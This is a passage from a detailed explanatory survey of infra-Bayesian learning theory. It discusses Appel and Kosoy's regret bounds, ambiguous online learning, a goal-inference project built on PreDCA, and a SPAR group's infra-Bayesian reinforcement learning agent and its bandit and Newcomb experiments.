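If β limits the total squared distance, α limits the total overstatement, and δ is the chance of failure, the agent's regret after T rounds is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here dec is the modified coefficient for the least favourable belief. The agent's loss therefore depends on how fast dec shrinks with ε. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound for every algorithm, but it is much weaker than its classical counterpart. The table leaves out logarithms and the estimation term.

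| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret grows at most like | Regret grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | (the lower bound doesn't apply) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |
| More slowly than any power of ε | (no power of T below 1) | Faster than every power of T below 1 |

A class is *power-law learnable* if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times T^p, for some p less than 1. In the third row of the table, the best exponent is between 3/4 and 5/6, and therefore below 1, but nobody knows its exact value. The bounds still determine whether a class is power-law learnable, provided that the agent can form good enough beliefs. The market ensures that it can for finite classes, and for infinite classes that a moderate number of hypotheses can approximate.

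A class that fails this test can still be learnable in a weaker sense. If the coefficient shrank like 1/log(1/ε), the average loss per round would go to zero, but halving that loss might require squaring the number of rounds.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two problems. For the linear problems in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, the new bound grows in proportion to the number of unknown parameters, as the bound for ordinary linear bandits does, whereas the earlier bound grew with the square of that number.

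The other problem is learning a robust Markov decision process in episodes. Tian and colleagues studied it in 2021 and showed that the weaker notion of regret is needed because, in some of these processes, regret against the best action in hindsight is exponential in episode length. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their bound on regret against the guaranteed reward was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy's bound is H√(S³AT). One factor of H in the older bound comes from a different reward scale. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is about 156,000 episodes for five states and two actions, and 20 million for ten states and two actions.

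The space of possible hypotheses about these processes has infinitely many dimensions, too many to estimate directly. The proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that specifies one recommended action for every state and step. For that action, the simpler hypothesis guarantees a minimum for the sum of the immediate reward and a score for the next state. It places no constraints on other actions. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and an agent with low regret under it also has low regret under the original.

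The paper doesn't address computational efficiency. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in the episodic problem. Such an algorithm exists for agents that can see which action the adversary took, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural when the adversary represents the unknown parts of the world.

### What the 2025 paper keeps from 2020

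When Filan interviewed Kosoy in 2021, he presented her and Appel's theory as an answer to two problems: non-realizability, and environments that can simulate the agent. The 2025 paper is mainly about non-realizability. It keeps credal sets, maximin, and regret relative to what a true hypothesis guarantees. The market replaces the prior. Each bettor's starting wealth acts as an initial weight, which changes with every outcome.

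The constant b, which kept an agent consistent when it revised its beliefs partway through a plan, no longer appears. Here the agent can choose a whole policy at the start of an episode and treat it as a single action. In the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent would compare the four possible policies before the coin toss, choose to say "tails" both times, and have nothing to revise afterwards.

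Some predictors still fit into this framework. A hypothesis can assign $100 to the policy of taking one box and $1 to the policy of taking both, which turns Newcomb's problem into an ordinary choice between two arms. But the outcome of a round can depend only on that round's choice and on the past. The framework therefore excludes a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next hundred rounds. The 2020 theory could handle such a predictor. The results on Markov decision processes cover even fewer cases, because the environment there responds only to states and actions that have occurred. The framework also keeps nothing from physicalism, since the agent has fixed actions and observations and is therefore separate from its world again.

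In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy wrote that she couldn't see how other approaches to non-realizability could reproduce two products of infra-Bayesianism: its treatment of Newcomb-like problems and its physicalism. The paper presented at a mainstream conference therefore covers the part of the theory that has the most competition from other approaches.

The agenda also lists four ways to continue Kosoy's work on bandits. The first was to find a measure of how hard a class is to learn, and Kosoy later added a note that decision-estimation theory had done "even better". The second was to cover the problem that Tian and colleagues had studied, and the third was to analyse computation. The remaining one is to study bandits with more general infradistributions, which would bring back b. None of the originators' papers since 2024 has done this. Kosoy suggests that these infradistributions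 could express agnostic guarantees, where the regret an agent may incur grows with the distance between the world and the agent's nearest hypothesis.

She emphasised the market when she announced the paper on the forum, in *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*. The market works on the same principle as logical induction, and she found it encouraging that two theories about uncertain computations could be unified in this way. Her 2017 forecaster already had this link, but the 2025 paper adds decisions and rates of learning. According to a footnote, a fuller treatment would need metacognition, which in the agenda means an agent that can run programs of its choice and learn from their outputs.

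The paper assumes no knowledge of infra-Bayesianism, as stated in its announcement. One reader, self-described as terrible at abstract thinking, translated it into an example about a trading firm and was told that the example was roughly right but covered only how beliefs form, not how the agent decides. Another asked for more explanation and was told "Read the paper! :)" and that the first 13 pages (of 83 in the published version) explain all the results.

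### Predicting several labels at once

*Ambiguous Online Learning* studies a learner that, in each round, sees a question x, predicts a set α of labels, and then sees one label y. The true hypothesis h* gives the set of labels that are possible for x, and an adversary can pick any of them as y. The setting has no actions, rewards or probabilities. In one of Kosoy's examples, the learner predicts the next symbol in a Python file. After "2=" the next symbol must be another equals sign, but after "2==" it could be a digit or a letter.

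A prediction is correct if

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The prediction must include the label that appears and exclude every label that the true hypothesis rules out. Suppose a car at a junction might turn left, go straight or turn right. The car turns left, and the true hypothesis is that a barrier blocks the right turn.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Left or straight | Correct |
| Left | Correct, but it would have been wrong if the car had gone straight |
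| Straight | Wrong: it leaves out what happened (overconfidence) |
| Left, straight or right | Wrong: it includes an impossible turn (underconfidence) |
| Straight or right | Wrong for both reasons |

The learner detects overconfidence immediately, because the car does something the learner had ruled out, but it may never detect underconfidence. If it allows for a right turn and the car turns left, the left turn doesn't show whether a right turn was possible.

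### Constant, √N or N

In ordinary online learning, each hypothesis gives one label per question. The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner while some hypothesis in the class still fits all the labels the adversary reveals. Suppose the learner must say whether numbers lie above a hidden threshold that has eight possible values. The adversary asks about the middle of the remaining range and always says the learner's answer is wrong. Each question halves the range, so the adversary can force three mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary can force a mistake in every round. For any class, the best learner's number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit or can equal the number of rounds.

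Kosoy uses two dimensions. L is the ordinary Littlestone dimension with whole sets as labels, as if the learner saw the full set h*(x) after each round. The *ambiguous Littlestone dimension*, AL, accounts for the learner seeing only one label from the set.

Kosoy defines AL with trees. Each branching point is a question, and its branches are labels that the adversary might show, one of which is the default. Every path ends in a hypothesis that allows all the labels along it. A step counts if it takes a branch other than the default, or if the final hypothesis rules out one of the labels at that branching point. AL is the largest number n for which some tree has at least n counted steps on every path. An adversary can use the tree as a strategy. If the learner's prediction omits one of the labels, the adversary shows that label. If the prediction includes them all, the adversary shows the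 default, and the prediction was underconfident if the final hypothesis rules one of them out. She proves that this strategy is the best possible, so AL restricted to trees with at most N levels equals the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case over N rounds.

In her main example, one position in an infinite list always has the label 1, while every other position may have 0 or 1. The learner isn't told which position this is. If it were shown the whole set each time, it could predict "0 or 1" at every new position and make only one mistake, so L is 1.

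Seeing one label at a time makes the problem much harder. In 10,000 rounds, an adversary can take 100 positions and ask about each up to 100 times, answering 1 for as long as the learner allows both labels. If the learner rules out 0, the adversary answers 0, making the prediction wrong, and moves to the next position. If the learner allows both labels all 100 times at some position, the adversary makes that position the special one, so all 100 predictions were underconfident. Either way, the learner makes at least 100 mistakes. It makes at most 200 if it rules out 0 at a position only after seeing 1 there 100 times in a row. Fewer than 100 positions can come up often enough to mislead it, and it makes at most 100 mistakes at the special position.

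Every class with finitely many labels follows one of three patterns, apart from logarithmic factors.

| L | AL | Mistakes in N rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | At most a constant, equal to AL |
| Finite | Infinite | About √N |
| Infinite | Infinite | N |

No class has a rate such as log N, because any tree with N² counted steps on every path can be turned into one with N counted steps and at most N² levels. An infinite AL therefore forces at least √N mistakes. When L is finite, a weighted vote among the hypotheses achieves roughly that number. The usual weighted vote lowers a hypothesis's weight when it is wrong, but this one raises the weight whenever the learner's prediction would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true. This continues until the hypothesis has enough influence to remove a label from the prediction. Randomizing predictions reduces the number of mistakes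 by at most a constant factor.

The same three rates were already known from *apple tasting*, a problem in which the learner finds out the true label, 0 or 1, only when it predicts 1. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) showed that the expected number of mistakes in this problem is constant, of order √T or of order T. Kosoy proves that every apple-tasting problem has an ambiguous counterpart with the same number of unavoidable mistakes. The list with one special position is the counterpart of a problem in which exactly one item has the label 1, and ruling out 0 corresponds to predicting 1. Kosoy extends the pattern to a much larger family of problems, with an exact count of mistakes.

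### Learning a model in parts

*Ambiguous Online Learning* keeps only one idea from the 2020 posts, that a hypothesis can be true while leaving much of the world unspecified. The paper doesn't use credal sets, maximin, the constant b, policies or physicalism, so it is closer to the 2017 work on forecasting. Kosoy mentions sets of probability distributions as a possible extension. She assumes that one of the partial hypotheses is true, and reports that early attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods don't work without it.

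On the forum, Kosoy described the paper as her first rigorous work on *compositional* learning, in which an agent builds its model of the world one part at a time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why she wants this. The number of states of the world grows exponentially with the number of objects in it (ten objects with ten states each have ten billion combinations), so an agent can't learn about every combination separately. An agent that learns in parts needs a notion of a partial model. Infra-Bayesianism has one, but maximin fills the gaps in it according to the agent's rewards. Kosoy left rewards out because she expected that learning the parts shouldn't depend so heavily on them.

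A reader asked why anyone trying to align a superintelligence would need this paper, and suggested that few people do work like Kosoy's partly because she doesn't explain why it is necessary. Kosoy answered that she had linked to the relevant part of the agenda, and she added a short summary. The paper uses cars, emojis and data compression to motivate the problem, and doesn't mention alignment in its main text.

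She was cautious about how much it had achieved. In unpublished results, AL behaved well under some ways of splitting a class into parts, but her attempts to turn this into efficient algorithms hadn't produced much. The market in the 2025 paper had also led her to think that an easier problem, where the learner predicts one label instead of a set, was more natural. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, who are outside the group, have studied a problem of this kind. In their framework, as Kosoy and Pathak describe it, each hypothesis gives a set of labels and the learner has to guess any one of them.

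## Uses by people outside the group

Similar work by outsiders, such as Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David's, isn't evidence that the theory has spread. One way to classify outside work is by what would happen if everything taken from infra-Bayesianism were removed. If the argument or program would stop working, the work uses the theory. If it would lose only a sentence and a bibliography entry, it merely cites the theory. If there is nothing to remove, the work is independent, however similar its mathematics. This test doesn't apply to work with Kosoy or Appel among its authors.

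People who pass the test for use may still have had training, money or advice from the originators. The extensions of physicalism and the logic all pass it, but they develop the theory further instead of applying it to a separate problem, which would be better evidence of uptake. Most of their authors, including Yegreg, who wrote *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, started work on the theory in SERI MATS, where Kosoy is a mentor. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* names only Ogren as its author, but it is meant to repair the originators' definitions.

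### A borrowed definition of intelligence

In August 2022, a team of SERI MATS trainees asked the forum for criticism of their plan for a month-long project, *Project proposal testing the IBP definition of agent*. They wanted to understand, simplify and repair PreDCA, Kosoy's alignment proposal based on infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP). In PreDCA, an AI looks for the agents that caused it to exist, works out which of them are its users, infers what they want and acts on it.

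Physicalism measures a program's intelligence by how rarely a random policy does as well at a given goal. The team planned to run this in reverse and infer the goal from the behaviour. If G is the agent and U a possible utility function, the formula, which comes from a talk by Kosoy, is

$$P(U)\propto 2^{-K(U)+g(G,U)},$$

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, and g(G, U) is G's intelligence on the assumption that U is its goal.

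Suppose a man takes a wrong turn while driving to a shop. The goal of reaching the shop takes 100 bits to describe, and one random policy in a thousand would do at least as well as he did, so g is about 10. The goal of reaching the shop by exactly that wrong turn takes 130 bits, and only one random policy in a million would do as well, so g is about 20. Subtracting the description length from g gives exponents of −90 and −110, which makes the simpler goal about a million times more likely. The formula therefore treats the wrong turn as a mistake rather than part of the man's goal.

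The team planned to try the definition on model agents on paper, then build a working method of inferring people's goals, and also publish an explanation of physicalism. They warned readers that they had probably misunderstood some of Kosoy's ideas. She replied that the plan was extremely ambitious and suggested starting with the version of the definition for agents that are separate from their environment. Because of the risks, she also advised against any implementation good enough to compete with neural networks. She offered to discuss the details in private, and the team accepted.

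*Finding Goals in the World Model* appeared later that month and is almost certainly the result, since it uses the same formula and the same two invented names, "Agentometer" and "Utiliscope". The team's mentor was John Wentworth, an alignment researcher outside Kosoy's group. Their design assumes an AI that learns a model of the world and plans by searching through it. The builders first train only the model, by having it predict observations. The Agentometer then searches the model for a chosen person's policy, and the Utiliscope applies the formula to that policy to infer the person's goal. The builders attach the part that chooses actions only when the inferred goal is good enough.

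The team kept the definition of intelligence and the formula but left out most of the surrounding theory. Their version averages over possible worlds using a single probability distribution, so it has no Knightian uncertainty. It also lacks the bridge transform, which in Kosoy and Appel's theory identifies the programs that are running. The team didn't know, even in principle, how to list the computations in a neural network's model of the world. They wrote a toy program with a handful of possible goals, policies and environments, in which the agent was separate from its surroundings. By the deletion test, the team used the physicalism paper but hardly used infra-Bayesianism.

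Nobody on the team reported testing the physicalist definition itself. One member said he now understood much better why physicalism was needed, because finding agents inside a world model had proved to be the main difficulty. Another no longer expected general AI to come from the kind of system the team had assumed. A third wanted more experiments on whether theoretical definitions work for neural networks. A reader asked why such exact mathematics was needed to pick out the user. The reader suggested that anyone who could already find agents in a model could look at which set of preferences became active as the AI talked to the user.

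LessWrong's tag page lists no explanation of physicalism by the team. Martín Soto posted a distillation of PreDCA, but it explains the proposal rather than using it.

### The first working agent

Four years later, fifteen people published *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper. The group worked through SPAR, a programme that gives newcomers to AI safety a research project and a mentor, in this case Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago. SPAR and an organisation called Kairos provided all the funding, and the group thanks neither originator. This makes the paper the most independent use of the theory so far, although SPAR belongs to the same AI safety community as the originators.

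The group calls its program the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The program handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which only the agent's knowledge carries over from one round to the next.

An infradistribution is usually an infinite set, so a computer can't store every member, but most members never affect the result. In the earlier example with outcomes A1, A0 and B, the credal set contained P, Q and all their mixtures. For any payoff, either P or Q gives the lowest expected value, so a program can store only those two, just as it can store a triangle as three corners. The SPAR group stores every infradistribution as a list of corners. The update rule turns straight lines into straight lines, so it never creates new corners, and the program can update each stored a-measure separately and then rescale them all.

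The program builds complicated beliefs from simple ones using the theory's two kinds of mixture. For a Knightian mixture, it just joins the hypotheses' lists of corners. A weighted mixture takes more computation, because it may need a corner for every way of choosing one corner from each hypothesis. Ten hypotheses with two corners each could produce 1,024. This is one reason to take seriously the group's concession that the program can handle only small sets of hypotheses.

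The probability distributions inside the a-measures cover infinite histories, so the program also has to store them in a compact form. For an arm that wins with a fixed probability, the order of wins and losses doesn't matter, so the program records only the number of pulls and wins. In each round, it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, follows the one with the highest, and updates its beliefs on what it observes.

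One experiment only checks that the program works. The group gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure and gave a Bayesian agent the same hypotheses, then had both play four two-armed bandits with the same random numbers. The agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts, because with a single a-measure there is no worst case to choose.

The next experiment adds Knightian uncertainty. Arm 1 pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly an adversary, picks both probabilities anew each round, so past results don't help predict them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents a round. Its regret against the better arm can reach 30 cents a round, when arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. The regret of an agent that always pulls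 arm 1 can reach 50 cents a round.

Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain that one of the four extreme combinations of probabilities was correct. Only one of these, with arm 1 at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, favours arm 1. The group acknowledges that a Bayesian who considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also choose arm 2, since it would then pay 60 cents on average and arm 1 would pay 50. So the experiment shows that a bad prior can be costly, not that Bayesians in general do worse.

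In the group's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor, whose accuracy is α, knows p. The average reward is

$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p).$$

Compared with never taking one box, always taking one box loses the agent $1 and gains it 10(2α − 1) dollars, so it is better whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate. The program chose correctly at every accuracy, but the group had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. The group says there is nothing to learn here, and there is also no Knightian uncertainty because everything is known. Any agent that could compare whole policies using the formula above would get the same answer.

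According to the abstract, the agent outperforms classical decision theories on this problem. It does earn more than an agent using causal decision theory, which takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in them. But an agent using evidential decision theory, which treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, takes one box and earns just as much. The group argues that evidential decision theory gives the right answer here for the wrong reason and can fail in similar problems, but reports no experiment in which it fails.

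### The trap bandit

The last experiment is the only one in which the agent learns under Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gives the reward more often also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000.

The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead assigns no probability to this and treats "safe" and "risky" as a Knightian mixture, though it does use ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. The greedy Bayesian agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other Bayesian agent uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acting as if that hypothesis were true.

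| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
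| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm sets off its trap on 1% of its pulls. On average, a pull of the trapped arm then yields 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm, and in a safe world a pull of the poorer arm yields 0.4 less than a pull of the better one. In the typical risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the trapped arm once, while the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In the typical safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the poorer arm 99 times.

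Both results occur because the worst case for each arm is almost always that the world is risky, so the infra-Bayesian agent acts as if it were certain of that. When an arm gives a high reward, the agent treats it as probably the trap and switches to the other arm. A greedy Bayesian agent that assigns 99% probability to a risky world does the same, so the first two rows are identical.

The Bayesian doesn't need nearly so accurate a prior to be careful. If the probability of a risky world is q, the higher-reward arm is worth about 0.7 − 10q and the other 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the trap whenever q is above about 4%. The group tested a prior of 1%, low enough to make that arm look attractive. A Bayesian with a prior of 10% would still have badly underestimated how common risky worlds were, but would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent.

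The title's claim is true of the comparisons the group ran. Across the two settings, the highest median regret was 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 609.6 for the greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior. But the claim is about classical agents in general, and a cautious Bayesian would match the infra-Bayesian agent's worst case in these tests. The group also openly reports that the infra-Bayesian agent does worse on average than a Bayesian that ignores the danger if fewer than about 4% of worlds are risky.

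The agent has the advantage of not needing a probability for "risky", but somebody still has to decide which worlds belong in the mixture. Critics of the theory had also objected to the kind of pessimism this agent shows. The usual reply is to give the more hopeful hypothesis some weight, but here that would mean choosing a probability for a safe world after all.

None of the experiments isolates what is new in infra-Bayesianism. An agent from the older literature on robust decision processes would also have pulled arm 2 in the interval test, but the group didn't include one. The group also didn't compare the update rule with conditioning each distribution separately, so the results don't show whether the constant b ever changed a choice.

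The group concedes that its agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. This is partly because the group compares the agent with someone who knows the true world, whereas the originators compare it with what a true hypothesis guarantees. By the originators' measure, the agent in the interval test has no regret, because arm 2 always averages at least the guaranteed 40 cents.

The originators' papers on bandits and decision-making contain that measure and algorithms whose regret by it grows only as the square root of the number of rounds. The SPAR group does not cite these papers. Its sources on infra-Bayesianism are five forum posts, of which two are from 2020, one is Kosoy's 2023 agenda, and two are parts of Gelb's sequence. The group cites Gelb for what goes wrong when the true world isn't among the hypotheses, but it cites the 2020 posts for the update rule and for the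 facts about minimal points that the program relies on, because Gelb's sequence omits both. Newcomers who wanted to build something with the full theory therefore still needed the posts that many readers had found too difficult, and at least one group worked through them.

### Citations and parallel work

As of October 2026, one outside paper is known to cite *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, and none is known to cite *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, either as a journal paper or as a thesis. Within the group, Kosoy and Pathak cite both, and Appel and Kosoy based *Regret Bounds* partly on the thesis. A full citation index may well contain more citations, and both publications are little more than a year old.

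The outside citation of infra-Bayesianism is in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than collecting reward. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations. Some of these programs stop making predictions partway through, so the probabilities they give to the next observation add up to less than one. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent complete ignorance of what comes next. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, which gives a credal set, and they value a policy by its worst case over that set.

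Whether the end of predictions is interpreted as death or as ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the predictions each time, before it pays. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of predictions means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should prefer action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because 1 is the lowest reward in the environment. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should prefer action 2. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation pays 0, as death does.

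Wyeth and Hutter found that the credal interpretation also has a computational advantage, since a program can approximate the resulting values from below in cases where the usual interpretation doesn't allow it. However, they don't think it justifies pessimism, because ignorance of what comes next is not in itself a reason to assume the worst.

They cite the originators' work only once, in a sentence noting that others have recently adapted imprecise probability for "robust" reinforcement learning. This is only a citation, because their main tools come from Gustave Choquet's work of the 1950s and from papers by Gilboa and Schmeidler, and none of their theorems depends on the originators' work. But they thank Kosoy for discussions of imprecise probability in sequential decisions, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which has also paid her, supported their work. They had closer contact with the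 originators than the SPAR group did, though that group used far more of the theory.

Britain's research agency ARIA has funded Kosoy's laboratory. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has his own alignment plan, and a long explanation of it is tagged "infra-Bayesianism" on the forum. Kosoy and Pathak cite him for examples of situations in which a single probability distribution isn't enough. None of this shows that the programme's researchers rely on any infra-Bayesian definition or theorem, so it doesn't count as a use.

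Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) worked independently. Their paper, *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, uses domain theory, a branch of computer science that approaches an exact object through a series of partial descriptions. In one example, a sensor will certainly read "high" for values between 0.6 and 1, certainly won't between 0.1 and 0.6, and might below 0.1. The range of values that count as critical is also only partly known. If every value is equally likely beforehand, their method gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 that a high reading is critical. Someone who had to choose exact boundaries might instead get a single figure such as 0.4.

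Edalat and colleagues do not cite any work on infra-Bayesianism, although Diffractor had posted *Inframeasures and Domain Theory* on the forum five years earlier. The SPAR group noticed the similarity and cites them. To update a credal set, Edalat and colleagues condition each distribution in it separately and report the range of the results. This is enough for inference, but an agent that judges its options by their worst case may abandon its earlier plans if it updates this way. They list sequential decision-making as future work.
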